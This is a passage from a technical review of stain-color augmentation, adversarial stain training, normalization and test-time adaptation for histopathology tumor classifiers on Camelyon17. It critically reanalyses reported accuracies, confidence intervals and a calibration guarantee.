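MorphGen's lead over the earlier method is also hard to interpret. Almost all the scores for competing methods match those Tomar and colleagues published, down to the standard deviations, but MorphGen trained under different conditions. It trained for 500 epochs (passes through the training data) instead of 50, and it averaged the weights of many versions of the network. Its patches were 512 pixels wide instead of 270, so each showed about 3.6 times as much tissue. Any of these differences could account for some of the 3.8-point lead on Camelyon17. To measure what the contrastive loss adds, one would need to compare MorphGen with an ordinary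 network trained in the same way, with the same color augmentation.

### Why the same method gets different scores

The word "Camelyon17" covers several different tests. The table below collects the accuracies at unseen hospitals with and without color variation.

| Network and starting weights | Training hospitals | Without color variation | With color variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, random | 3 | 65.2% | 90.5% |
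| DenseNet-121, pretrained on unlabeled Camelyon17 patches | 3 | 91.4% | 95.3% (frequency mixing) |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained as CLIP | 3 | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on photographs | 1 | 62.4% | 85.5% |

Architecture and pretraining clearly matter, but pretraining doesn't guarantee a high score on held-out hospitals. The ResNet-50 in the last row started from pretrained weights and still scored only 62.4%. It was trained on data from just one hospital, and its pretraining was much smaller in scale than CLIP's.

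The studies also selected models differently. Gao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues used a fourth hospital to decide which version of each network to keep, whereas Tomar and colleagues used only patients from the training hospital. Validating on a fourth hospital can reveal before testing that a network depends on color, and the choice of validation hospitals matters, as Faryna and colleagues' unstable networks showed. The learning rate also affected how methods compared at the training and test hospitals, so Gao and colleagues used the same one for every method.

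Results for unaugmented networks vary widely from run to run. Gao and colleagues' standard error of 2.6 implies a standard deviation of about 12 points across single runs, so an average of five runs could easily fall anywhere between 55% and 75%. Koh and colleagues' 70.3% for the same design is therefore compatible with Gao and colleagues' 65.2%. Jitter reduces the standard deviation to about 4 points, which is a benefit in its own right for a developer who will deploy only one network.

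The studies also report different metrics, and a PR-AUC from one can't be compared with an accuracy or an AUC from another. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of tumor patches and 10% of healthy ones. On the balanced WILDS data, its accuracy and precision are both 90%. On Wagner and colleagues' patches, of which 7% are tumor, its accuracy is still 90%, but its precision is only 40%.

### One test hospital is a small sample

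The standard error of 0.9 points for HED jitter reflects variation between networks that Gao and colleagues trained and tested at the same hospital, and doesn't account for variation between hospitals. The test patches all come from ten slides, and their unusual appearance probably makes the gain from jitter larger than it would be at a typical hospital.

In Tomar and colleagues' results, accuracy with color augmentation ranged from 74.8% to 93.1% depending on which hospital supplied the training data. Color augmentation raised accuracy by 23 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12 to 34 when the five training hospitals are treated as the sample. The smallest gain at any hospital was 13 points. This interval is only approximate because the five tests share most of their test slides, but the benefit of varying color is hard to doubt.

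Smaller differences can't be distinguished from zero when each training hospital counts as one observation. Adding masks to color augmentation gains 6.3 points, with an interval of about −3 to 16. Tomar and colleagues also compare their combined method with L2D, a learned augmentation that generates diverse image styles, using the same color changes for both. Their method scores 2.7 points higher on Camelyon17, with a reported p-value of 0.00002. Such a small value seems to require counting all 50 trained networks as separate observations. With one observation per training hospital, the p-value is about 0.2.

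Scores on the official split also have little room to improve. The best are now 96% to 97%, and some of the remaining errors may be on patches at the edge of a tumor, where a single pixel of the outline decides the label. Researchers have compared methods on the same ten test slides since 2020, so some of the latest gains may come from choices that suit those slides in particular.

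## Training against worst-case stain color

HED jitter changes colors at random, regardless of what the classifier has learned. Calibrated Adversarial Stain Augmentation (CASA), which Hong proposed in 2026, instead searches for the change to each training patch's stain vectors and concentrations that most increases the classifier's loss, then trains the classifier on the altered patch. On the WILDS split, CASA reached 93.9% accuracy at the test hospital, the highest of the ten methods compared.

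### One training step

CASA repeats these steps for every batch of 32 patches.

1. Estimate a reference stain matrix, W_ref, with Macenko's method. For every pixel, find the stain concentrations, h₀, that come closest to its optical density.
2. Run the patch through the classifier and calculate how the loss would respond to a small change in the direction of each stain vector and in the overall strength of each stain.
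3. Change them slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a change exceeds its budget, pull it back to the limit. The stain vectors keep a length of 1 throughout.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has taken five steps.
6. Rebuild the patch with the Beer-Lambert formula, and update the classifier's weights to lower its loss on the rebuilt patch. The label stays the same.

The search in steps 2 to 5 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although here it climbs toward a higher loss. Written as a formula, training looks for the weights θ that minimize the average over patches of

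maximum over ‖δ_W‖ ≤ τ_W and ‖δ_h‖ ≤ τ_H of loss(f_θ(I₀ exp(−(W_ref + δ_W)(h₀ ⊙ (1 + δ_h)))), y)

δ_W is the change to the stain vectors and δ_h the relative change in each stain's strength. The symbol ⊙ means that each stain's concentration is multiplied by its own factor. The limits τ_W and τ_H are the budget.

Describing a direction in three-dimensional space takes two angles, so the search adjusts only four angles and two strengths. Each of the five steps needs its own pass through the network, so training takes about six times as much computation as usual. New slides need no extra processing.

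Unlike random jitter, worst-case search can reverse a misleading link between color and label. Suppose the average hematoxylin concentration is 0.5 in healthy training patches and 0.7 in tumor patches, and the budget allows changes of 20%. Random changes leave both averages unchanged, so a dark patch is still more likely to be tumor. If the classifier relies on darkness, the worst-case search raises the healthy average to 0.60 and lowers the tumor average to 0.56, so healthy patches are now darker on average and darkness misleads the classifier. If the classifier then learned to associate paleness with tumor, the search would make healthy patches paler and tumor patches darker.

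### The scores on Camelyon17

Hong trained a DenseNet-121 from random weights for ten epochs with each method and repeated this five times. The table gives the averages, with the spread between runs in brackets. The worst-group score is probably the accuracy on the hardest of the ten test slides.

| Method | Change to the training images | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
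| CASA | Stain vectors and strengths that raise the loss | 93.9% (1.6) | 84.9% (0.9) |
| HED-strong | Random stain amounts, s = 0.2 | 88.4% (7.3) | 76.1% (13.5) |
| RandStainNA | Random color statistics based on the training images | 85.2% (6.7) | 57.6% (21.3) |
| HED-light | Random stain amounts, s = 0.05 | 80.4% (6.6) | 66.1% (10.3) |
| Macenko normalization | One reference appearance | 78.0% (14.7) | 46.0% (17.5) |
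| Bilevel-Stain | Stain vectors and strengths that lower the loss | 71.4% (12.7) | 43.2% (14.5) |
| DANN | None; penalizes features that reveal the hospital | 69.8% (4.1) | 53.1% (5.8) |
| Adversarial style augmentation | Style changes inside the network that raise the loss | 64.8% (9.8) | 46.8% (9.3) |
| Unaugmented | None | 63.9% (11.3) | 36.1% (9.4) |
| AdvST | Generic color and sharpness changes that raise the loss | 56.4% (7.1) | 31.7% (14.9) |

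CASA's 30-point gain over unaugmented training is far too large to be chance. Its 5.5-point lead over HED-strong is less certain. With five runs each and the spreads in the table, the 95% confidence interval for that lead runs from about −3.5 to 14.5 points. A single bad run could account for most of it. For example, four HED-strong runs at 91.7% and one at 75.3% would give the reported average and spread.

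The difference in consistency is better supported. The spread of CASA's scores is less than a quarter of HED-strong's, and if the scores are normally distributed, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

However, the random baseline could be stronger. With the same architecture and hospitals, Gao and colleagues' HED jitter reached 90.5% on a budget between 0.05 and 0.1, whereas Hong's HED-light, at the bottom of that range, reached only 80.4%. The two studies trained and selected their networks differently, so the 3.4-point gap between Gao and colleagues' jitter and CASA may have little to do with the choice between random and worst-case changes. CLIP scored 96.0% on this test without stain augmentation, so pretraining can matter more than either kind of change.

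### Does the worst case beat random changes?

HED-strong and CASA change color in different spaces, although Hong concludes from comparing them that adversarial changes beat random ones "in the same space". HED-strong keeps each dye's color fixed, changes its amount by up to 20% and tints the whole patch, including bare glass. CASA can change the color of each dye and can almost remove a stain or almost double it, but it leaves the glass white. CASA's advantage could therefore come from varying the dye colors, from allowing larger changes or from its adversarial search.

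The table has no row that isolates the effect of the search, which would require drawing δ_W and δ_h at random from CASA's own budget and keeping everything else the same. *Improving Stain Invariance of CNNs for Segmentation* (Abutalip, Saeed and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of what random changes to stain vectors can do. The researchers trained networks to outline tissue structures on slides stained with hematoxylin and the brown dye DAB, then tested them on slides from other sources. The table below shows results on H&E-stained kidney biopsies. The Dice score measures how well the predicted outline overlaps the true one, from 0 to 1.

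| Random change during training | Dice score, ResNet-50 | Dice score, ConvNeXt-Tiny |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.760 |
| Stain vectors, light | 0.634 | 0.756 |
| Stain vectors, strong | 0.738 | 0.787 |
| Hue, saturation and brightness | 0.668 | 0.812 |

The strong version changes every entry of each stain vector separately, which Abutalip and colleagues say produces "more clinically-questionable samples". It still did better than the light version with both networks. Random stain vectors, chosen without any search, closed much of the gap between the older ResNet-50 and the newer network. Random draws from CASA's budget might therefore do well too, although this experiment involved a different task and a much larger change of stain.

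Bilevel-Stain comes closest to the missing random-draw control. It searches the same parameters as CASA but chooses changes that lower the loss, and it scored 22.5 points lower than CASA. The gap is good evidence that the direction of the search matters, but it doesn't show that CASA would beat random draws, because Bilevel-Stain is probably worse than random. If the classifier relies on darkness, changes that lower the loss will make tumor patches darker and healthy ones paler, which strengthens the shortcut.

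### A possible normalization effect

CASA also rebuilds every training patch from two stains, which could make patches from different hospitals look more alike even without the search. The size of this effect depends on which stain vectors the software uses to calculate each patch's concentrations, which Hong doesn't specify. If it uses the patch's own vectors and then rebuilds the patch with W_ref, it is performing Macenko normalization toward the batch's average appearance. If it uses W_ref for both steps, an unperturbed patch is almost unchanged.

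Even then, rebuilding removes any color that the two stains can't explain. In the earlier example, a scanner records the light purple pixel as (169, 124, 190). The closest mixture has concentrations of 0.64 and 0.28, which gives a rebuilt pixel of (164, 123, 205) and removes most of the scanner's cast. At a new hospital, however, the classifier receives the original image with its cast, so removing the cast during training could also leave it less prepared.

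Macenko normalization alone scored 14 points above unaugmented training in the same table, so an effect of this kind could be substantial. If Bilevel-Stain rebuilds patches in the same way, its score of 71.4% suggests that rebuilding doesn't explain most of CASA's success. Training with the search off and the rebuilding on would show how much rebuilding contributes.

### Why generic adversarial changes did worse

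AdvST finished last, 7.5 points below unaugmented training. Zheng, Huai and Zhang (2023), in *AdvST*, had developed the method for ordinary images. It chains up to three standard edits, such as rotation or a change of hue, and adjusts their strengths to maximize

loss(f_θ(x′), y) − λ‖v − v′‖²

where x′ is the edited image, and v and v′ are the network's internal descriptions of the original and the edited image. The second term takes the place of a fixed budget. It penalizes edits that change the description so much that the image may no longer show the same thing.

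Zheng and colleagues tested AdvST on ordinary images. They trained a network on one set of handwritten digits and tested it on four others. Accuracy was 49.3% with ordinary training, 54.6% with a method that searches for damaging changes to individual pixels, and 80.1% with AdvST. This supports the idea behind CASA, that the search should adjust a few meaningful properties of an image. On DomainNet, a harder collection with 345 kinds of object, AdvST scored 27.1%, only slightly better than the best competing method at 26.9%.

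Hong let AdvST adjust hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness in tissue images, and concluded that adversarial augmentation needs stain-specific parameters "to help rather than hurt". The table doesn't establish this. The confidence interval for the difference between AdvST and unaugmented training runs from about −22 to 7 points, so AdvST may not have hurt performance. Hong also trained every method for only ten epochs, whereas Zheng and colleagues trained for 50 to 200.

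Color changes that don't model staining have done well on tissue in other studies. In the 2019 experiment, strong random changes in hue and saturation performed as well as HED jitter. L2D, the learned augmentation that Tomar and colleagues tested, doesn't model staining either. Used without other color augmentation, it raised average accuracy at unseen Camelyon17 hospitals from 62.4% to 77.8%. The poor result for AdvST may therefore be specific to that method or to the way it was run here.

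### How CASA sets its budget

CASA derives its budgets from the training images. For each of 1,000 images, the software measures the angle between the image's stain matrix and the average one, and the ratio of the image's 99th-percentile concentration to the average image's. It sets each budget near the top of the measured values, so that almost all the images fall within it.

How near the top depends on the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality, which limits how far the distribution in a sample can stray from the distribution it was drawn from. For n independent draws, the chance that the two differ anywhere by more than ε is at most

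2 exp(−2nε²)

Hong wants each budget to cover 95% of cases and allows a 5% chance that the guarantee fails. Since there are two budgets, each may fail with a probability of 2.5%. Setting the expression above to 0.025 gives

ε = √(ln 80 / 2n)

With n = 1,000, ε is 0.047. The software adds this margin to the desired 95% and sets each budget at the 99.7th percentile of the measured values. This gives τ_W = 20.2 degrees and τ_H = 0.987, so a stain's strength can change by up to 98.7%.

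Hong interprets this as a guarantee that each stain parameter of a new hospital falls within its budget with at least 95% confidence. But the 1,000 images are patches from three hospitals, and patches from one hospital share its dyes, protocol and scanner. If the patches were drawn at random from the training set, the calculation holds for another patch from those hospitals. For a new hospital, each hospital counts as one independent draw, so the sample size is three.

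The formula then demands far more data. No percentile is higher than the 100th, so ε can't exceed 0.05, which requires

n ≥ ln 80 / (2 × 0.05²) = 4.382 / 0.005 = 876.4

or 877 hospitals. The table shows the most that the formula could guarantee for different units.

| Independent unit | Number | Margin ε | Highest coverage the formula can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 1,000 | 0.047 | 95.3% |
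| Slide | 30 | 0.270 | 73.0% |
| Hospital | 3 | 0.855 | 14.5% |
| Hospital | 877 | 0.050 | 95.0% |

The DKW inequality requires more hospitals than necessary here because it controls error across the whole distribution, while the budget depends only on the upper end. If the developer sets the budget at the largest value found at any hospital, 72 hospitals are enough for the same guarantee, because 0.95 to the power of 72 is just under 0.025. With three hospitals, the budget is guaranteed to cover only 29% of new ones.

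The 1,000 calibration images also contain no variation between scanners, although the classifier is tested on images from a new scanner. Tomar and colleagues' description of the centers shows that the three WILDS training hospitals shared a scanner.

### A budget wider than real staining

The budget may well cover the test hospital's stain colors because it is so large. The example's hematoxylin and eosin vectors are only 39 degrees apart. If each can turn by 20.2 degrees, they can coincide, which gives the nuclei and their surroundings the same hue.

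The strength budget is more extreme. It allows a 98.7% reduction in hematoxylin, which changes a dark nucleus with a hematoxylin concentration of 1.5 and no eosin from (96, 89, 165) to (252, 252, 254), almost the color of bare glass. A tumor patch whose nuclei have vanished in this way is still labeled "tumor". Dunn and colleagues measured day-to-day variation in one clinical laboratory and found a standard deviation of 23 to 30%, so a 98.7% drop is more than three standard deviations. Schoenpflug and colleagues instead choose their extremes from slides that laboratories actually stained, and they still exclude two conditions with overnight hematoxylin as unrealistically intense.

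The budget is so wide partly because it reflects tissue content and estimation error as well as staining. It is set at the 99.7th percentile of 1,000 values, so only about three images lie beyond the limit and a handful of unusual patches determines it. A patch of fat or empty background contains little hematoxylin however well the laboratory stained it. Macenko's method can also misjudge the stain vectors of a small patch. In the earlier example of a patch with crowded nuclei, the estimated eosin vector was off by 26 degrees, more than the angular budget. Estimating stains for entire slides would remove much of this error but leave only 30 measurements.

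The classifier reached 93.9% accuracy, so these extremes didn't ruin it. The search may not reach the extremes in five steps. Unrealistic colors also did little harm in the 2019 experiment, and the same may be true here as long as the tissue remains visible. A narrower budget might work better, but Hong reports results for only one budget.

### Coverage is not a limit on errors

Even if the budget were certain to cover the new hospital's stain parameters, that alone wouldn't limit the classifier's mistakes there. The worst-case error on similar tissue would also have to be low, and Hong doesn't report it. Measuring it would be difficult because a five-step search can miss the most damaging color and underestimate the error.

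The guarantee also treats the stain vectors and the strengths separately. If each has a 5% chance of lying outside its budget, the probability that both lie inside is at least 90%. The software measures angles from the average stain matrix of the calibration images but starts each search from the reference matrix of the current batch. A hospital's stain vectors can therefore be 20 degrees from the average matrix and further from the reference matrix.

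CASA misclassified 6.1% of patches on average and about 15% in the worst group. Those errors could come from colors the search missed, patches that are hard to classify at any hospital, or differences outside the stain model, such as blur.

### Stain changes and tiny pixel changes

Most research on worst-case changes to images studies a different kind of change from stain color, in which each pixel may change independently but only by an amount too small to notice. In *Now You See It, Now You Don't*, Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) studied such changes in pathology. They trained a network to find breast tumor cells, and it reached an AUC of 0.96. Yet for every image they tested, they found an imperceptible change that reversed the network's prediction. A pathologist who twice labeled the original and altered versions of 20 tumor images recognized 17 and 18 of the originals as tumor, and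 18 of the altered versions both times.

Foote and colleagues pointed out that scanning, compression and staining also make small changes to pixel values. They suggested that human-interpretable features might make a classifier more robust to both deliberate and natural changes. This gave developers a reason to hope that protecting against one kind of change would help with the other, but Foote and colleagues didn't test this in their experiment.

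The two families overlap very little. A common limit on pixel changes is 2 steps out of 255 in each color channel. In the light purple pixel (169, 124, 207), a 3% increase in hematoxylin is enough to lower the red value by 2. A classifier that withstands every pixel change within this limit is therefore protected against only very slight changes in staining. CASA's six numbers apply to a whole patch, whereas pixel changes can alter each of the 27,648 color values in a 96-by-96-pixel patch independently. Almost none of the fine patterns that these values can form look like a change of stain.

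In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested whether training on pixel changes helps at a new hospital. They started with a pretrained ResNet-50, trained it on four Camelyon17 hospitals and tested it on the fifth. One version trained equally on original images and images with worst-case pixel changes. Another, called TRADES, also penalized differences between predictions for the original and altered images.

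| Training | Original images, training hospitals | Original images, new hospital | Altered pixels, training hospitals | Altered pixels, new hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 93.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Half original, half altered | 95.3% | 91.4% | 83.3% | 61.0% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 90.5% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

Training on pixel changes gave strong protection against them, and much of that protection carried over to the new hospital. But it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by a similar amount at every hospital, including the new one, so the accuracy gap between the training hospitals and the new one hardly changed. The gap was 3.9 points with ordinary training, 3.9 with the first method and 3.1 with TRADES.

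The same training did more damage on ordinary photographs, lowering accuracy at new locations from 44.1% to 27.5% on a set of wildlife pictures. Alhamoud and colleagues suggest that it did less damage on tissue images because pixel changes resemble the real differences between hospitals. But if pixel changes did resemble those differences, training on them should have narrowed the gap.

A study of two other cancers supports the same conclusion. In *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology*, Ghaffari Laleh, Truhn and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a public American collection to identify subtypes of kidney and stomach cancer, then tested them on patients from Aachen and Bern. The table gives the AUC on these patients' unaltered images for a convolutional network (ResNet) and a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that relates distant parts of an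 image to one another.

| Cancer and network | Ordinary training | Trained on pixel changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney, ResNet | 0.960 | 0.954 |
| Kidney, ViT | 0.958 | 0.938 |
| Stomach, ResNet | 0.782 | 0.754 |
| Stomach, ViT | 0.768 | 0.737 |

All four scores at the outside hospitals fell slightly. The two kidney networks also show that a network can have one kind of robustness without the other. With ordinary training, they did equally well on the Aachen patients, but under the strongest pixel changes in the main test, the ResNet's AUC dropped to 0.429 and the ViT's only to 0.827.

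*A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) covers far more networks, over 500 across three WILDS datasets. On Camelyon17, training on pixel changes had no consistent effect on robustness to shifts, averaged over two unseen hospitals and mild artificial corruptions. The researchers chose the training settings at random and caution that better settings might have revealed a benefit. They also found that accuracy under one kind of shift only weakly predicted accuracy under another.

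Comparisons between finished classifiers are more mixed. In Tomar and colleagues' tests, L2D had the second-best accuracy at unseen hospitals but lost a lot of accuracy under pixel changes. Their own mask-based method did well on both tests. Neither a faint pixel pattern nor a change of stain can alter the shape and arrangement of nuclei much, so relying on these features could make a classifier robust to both, without one kind of robustness causing the other.

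Pathology foundation models show a similar partial link. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) searched for the most harmful change within each of a series of increasing size limits, then averaged each model's AUC over the series. The twelve foundation models and two ResNets scored roughly 0.6 to 0.75 under stain and color changes and 0.4 to 0.6 under pixel changes, which here included noise, brightness and compression. The average can fall below 0.5 because the search pushes each image toward the wrong answer. Pixel changes look more harmful, but the comparison depends on how large a change the researchers allowed of each kind.

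Four models, EXAONEPath, Virchow2, UNI2 and Phikon v2, ranked near the top throughout, so the models that tolerated one family best also tended to tolerate the other. However, a high rank does not guarantee safety. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, found that a single faint pattern designed against one foundation model also lowered the accuracy of six others, including Virchow2, whose accuracy at identifying colorectal tissue fell from 97% to 26%.

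All the training experiments here train classifiers against pixel changes and test them on data from new hospitals. Hong didn't test CASA against tiny pixel changes, so we don't know whether worst-case stain training protects against them at all. Because the two families overlap so little, a developer who needs both kinds of robustness should test for each separately.

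## Later comparisons of normalization, augmentation and learned stain invariance

In the 2019 experiment, random color augmentation worked better than normalization, and adding normalization to augmentation rarely helped. The networks were small and only classified patches. Researchers have since compared the two approaches on other tasks, with larger networks and newer normalizers. They have also tried learned stain invariance, which penalizes the network for internal features that reveal a slide's staining, without changing the images.

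### Ten methods for outlining cells

In *Stain Consistency Learning*, Yeung, Watts and colleagues (2026) compared ten methods on two datasets for segmentation, the task of outlining every cell or nucleus. For H&E-stained colon tissue, they trained on patches from one source and tested on four others. For pig heart muscle stained with Masson's trichrome, which highlights connective tissue, they trained on one of four hearts and tested on the other three, repeating this for each heart.

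Their own method starts with an augmentation similar to RandStainNA. The software estimates each training image's stain vectors with Macenko's method, then fits normal distributions to the vectors and to the mean and spread of the stain concentrations. During training it draws new values from these distributions, so it varies both the colors and the amounts of the dyes.

The second part is a consistency loss. For each patch, the software makes two versions with the same concentration statistics but different stain vectors. The network outlines the cells in both, and training adds the penalty

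(1/m) Σ |p_i − p′_i|

where p_i and p′_i are the network's outputs for pixel i in the two versions, and the sum covers the m pixels inside true cells. The penalty discourages the network from changing its answer when only the dye colors change, but leaves it free to use differences in darkness. It would also be zero if the network made the same mistake twice, so training still needs the ordinary segmentation loss.

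The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. An outline counts as correct if it overlaps a true cell by at least half.

| Method | H&E nuclei | Trichrome cells |
|---|---|---|
| Yeung and colleagues' augmentation and consistency loss | 0.709 | 0.756 |
| Their augmentation alone | 0.706 | 0.745 |
| HED jitter | 0.698 | 0.738 |
| H&E-adversarial network (learned invariance) | 0.680 | – |
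| RandStainNA | 0.672 | 0.740 |
| No stain method | 0.672 | 0.736 |
| Reinhard normalization | 0.652 | 0.735 |
| Macenko normalization | 0.622 | 0.719 |
| Vahadane normalization | 0.611 | 0.722 |
| StainGAN (normalization by a generative network) | 0.540 | – |

No normalizer improved the overall score on either dataset. On the H&E images, compared with the network without a stain method, HED jitter did better on all four test sets and Macenko normalization did worse on all four. This consistency is better evidence than the tiny p-values that Yeung and colleagues report, because the many images in a test set come from only a few sources.

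The consistency loss contributed little on the H&E images, where augmentation alone produced 0.034 of the 0.037 gain. It contributed about half of the smaller gain on trichrome. However, the trichrome images all come from one group's dataset and one Hamamatsu machine, so they contain little of the variation between laboratories that normalization is meant to remove.

RandStainNA made no difference on the H&E images. Taking its colors from a single source may have been one reason, but when Yeung and colleagues took the color statistics from larger, unlabeled collections, no method's F1 score changed by more than 0.003.

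### A seven-point gap on colorectal patches

A result in *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?* (Chen, Foit and colleagues, 2026) seems to favor normalization. They tested nine pathology foundation models, large encoders pretrained on many slides, on identifying nine types of colorectal tissue. Balanced accuracy averaged 94.0% on a normalized dataset and 86.9% on its unnormalized version. Test-time augmentation, their main subject, averages a model's predictions over rotated and mirrored copies of a patch. It gained only 0.3 points on either version, so they recommend prioritizing stain normalization.

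Chen and colleagues froze each encoder and trained two linear classifiers on its features, one with 100,000 normalized patches and the other with 100,000 unnormalized ones. They computed the features from a single view of each training patch, so neither classifier was trained with color augmentation. The gap therefore shows the difference between normalizing and doing nothing about color, as in the 2017 study by Ciompi and colleagues.

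Chen and colleagues list two training collections but only one test collection, of about 7,200 patches. If they tested both classifiers on those patches, the seven-point gap comes entirely from the change in training images. If the test patches are also normalized, the second classifier was trained on unnormalized images and tested on normalized ones. The gap would then measure the effect of a mismatch between training and test colors, and a hospital that normalized neither set might not see the same drop.

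The type of classifier also affects the gap. When Chen and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with one that takes a vote among the ten most similar training patches, the scores were 94.2% and 89.9%. With a small network with two hidden layers, the scores were 93.9% and 85.5%. The encoders' features were the same each time, so part of the loss must arise in the classifier.

The gap also varies widely between encoders.

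| Encoder | Normalized | Unnormalized | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 92.2% | 76.4% | 15.8 |
| Phikon-v2 | 91.6% | 89.5% | 2.1 |
| Virchow | 94.5% | 81.6% | 12.9 |
| Virchow2 | 94.8% | 91.6% | 3.2 |
| UNI | 93.2% | 85.8% | 7.4 |
| UNI2 | 95.5% | 93.0% | 2.5 |
| H-Optimus-1 | 95.0% | 94.4% | 0.6 |

In all three families, the second version lost much less than the first. With H-Optimus-1, normalization made almost no difference. The average of seven points is therefore a poor guide for developers using recent encoders.

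### Normalizers that learn from data

The classical normalizers depend on a template and on fixed rules for estimating the stains. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Stain Normalization for Cross-Domain Medical Histology*, replaced both with a trainable module called BeerLaNet, which sits in front of the classifier. For each image, it looks for a background color x₀, color vectors s_i and density maps d_i that minimize

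½‖x₀1ᵀ − X − SDᵀ‖² + λ Σ ‖s_i‖(γ‖d_i‖₁ + ‖d_i‖₂)

X contains the logarithms of the pixel values, S contains the vectors, and D contains the maps. The first term measures how badly the colors reproduce the image, as in Vahadane's method. The second term favors solutions with few colors and little dye, so the module can start with eight colors and drop the unnecessary ones.

BeerLaNet runs ten rounds of adjustment and treats each round as a layer of the network, so training can tune the starting colors and the penalty weights λ and γ to reduce the classifier's errors. The module discards the estimated colors and passes on only the density maps, mixed down to three channels.

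Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026), in *SemaNorm*, train a separate small network instead. They distort a patch's stain colors at random and teach the network to restore the original. Tellez and colleagues had trained their own normalizer in much the same way in 2019. SemaNorm adds two terms to the loss:

‖G(x′) − x‖₁ + 0.5[1 − cos(F(G(x′)), F(x))] + 0.5‖N(G(x′)) − N(x)‖₁

Here x is the original patch, x′ the distorted one and G the normalizer. F is a frozen foundation model whose feature vectors for the original and restored patches should point in the same direction. N is a frozen network that maps the nuclei, whose positions should not change.

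Both groups tested on the official WILDS split of Camelyon17, as Hong did for worst-case training. The table shows accuracy at the held-out test hospital.

| Study | No normalization | Reinhard | Macenko | New normalizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong | 63.9% | – | 78.0% | – |
| Xu and colleagues | 85.2% | 94.6% | 95.9% | 91.4% (BeerLaNet) |
| Chattoraj and colleagues | 78.1% | 83.2% | 85.7% | 91.6% (SemaNorm) |

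Macenko normalization beat no normalization by 8 to 14 points in all three studies, so normalization can help on this test. But accuracy with Macenko normalization ranges from 78% to 96%, so it is hard to say how good any normalizer is in general. Macenko's benefit also depends on the hospital. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, it gained 10.7 points at the test hospital but only 2.4 at the validation hospital, where BeerLaNet gained 6.7.

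BeerLaNet did better on blood smears, where laboratories use other dyes and hemoglobin adds its own color. On one task, identifying the life stage of malaria parasites, it reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 38.8% for Vahadane normalization and 21.3% without normalization. A normalizer that can adjust its number of colors is probably most useful where the two-stain model fits badly.

These two studies don't overturn the 2019 result, because neither compares its normalizer with a classifier trained on stain augmentation. Hong's experiment includes that comparison, and strong HED jitter beat Macenko normalization by 10 points, although the results for both varied a lot between runs.

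SemaNorm itself depends on random stain changes. Without them, the network could learn to copy its input, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 75.0%, below the accuracy without normalization. Removing the foundation-model term or the nuclei term lowered accuracy by only 3.0 and 2.4 points, respectively. A developer could apply the same random changes directly to the classifier's training images and avoid normalizing every new slide. Chattoraj and colleagues didn't test whether that would work as well.

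They also report that SemaNorm preserves tissue structure best. A nucleus detector matched 94% of the original nuclei after SemaNorm normalization, compared with 88% after Macenko and 84% after Reinhard. However, Macenko and Reinhard recolor each pixel separately and can't move a nucleus, so their lower scores may mostly reflect the detector's sensitivity to color.

### Recoloring new slides with a diffusion model

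*Test-Time Stain Adaptation with Diffusion Models for Histopathology Image Classification* (Tsai, Chen and Lu, 2024) leaves the classifier unchanged and adapts each new patch to it in four steps. The method uses a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Both the diffusion model and the classifier need images from only one hospital.

1. Estimate the patch's stain vectors, w_t. Take the training hospital's vectors, w_s, from a representative tumor patch.
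2. Add noise to the patch.
3. Let the diffusion model remove some of the noise and predict a clean image.
4. Correct the prediction so that it keeps the original tissue pattern, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until no noise remains.

The correction works in optical density. If v is the optical density of the new patch and v̂ that of the predicted image, the corrected value is

A†v + (I − A†A)v̂, with A = w_t w_s†

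where † marks a pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that has none. With two stains, the first part works out to the patch's own stain concentrations combined with the training hospital's stain vectors. Macenko and Vahadane normalization do the same, apart from rescaling the concentrations. The diffusion model supplies only the second part, the color that the training hospital's two stains can't produce.

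This explains why the method preserves structure well, but it also makes it unclear how much a slow diffusion model adds to ordinary recoloring. Tsai and colleagues compared the method's tumor classification results with those of other diffusion methods and two augmentations, but not with those of Macenko or Vahadane normalization.

The table shows their results on Camelyon17 for a classifier trained on hospital 1.

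| Test hospital | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.1% | 98.8% | 0.939 | 0.932 |
| 3 | 71.3% | 58.1% | 0.825 | 0.866 |
| 4 | 97.9% | 99.4% | 0.988 | 0.987 |
| 5 | 7.0% | 87.2% | 0.525 | 0.844 |
| Average | 62.6% | 85.9% | 0.819 | 0.907 |

Hospital 5 accounts for about nine-tenths of the average gain in AUC. Most patches in this dataset are healthy, so the unadapted classifier's 7% accuracy at hospital 5 means that it labeled nearly every patch as tumor. At hospital 3, adapting the patches improved their ranking but lowered accuracy, because the scores shifted relative to the fixed cutoff.

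Hospital 1 also seems to have been a favorable choice of training data. When Tsai and colleagues trained on each hospital in turn, the average AUC after adaptation was only 0.740. They report higher accuracy than RandStainNA (81.5% against 75.2%), but RandStainNA's AUC was 0.159. Its scores mostly ranked the two classes in reverse, so there was probably something wrong with that baseline.

### Penalizing features that reveal the stain

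Learned invariance changes how the network trains and leaves the images unchanged. Researchers often call it adversarial learning. Here, "adversarial" means that two parts of one network compete, not that training searches for damaging images, as worst-case training does.

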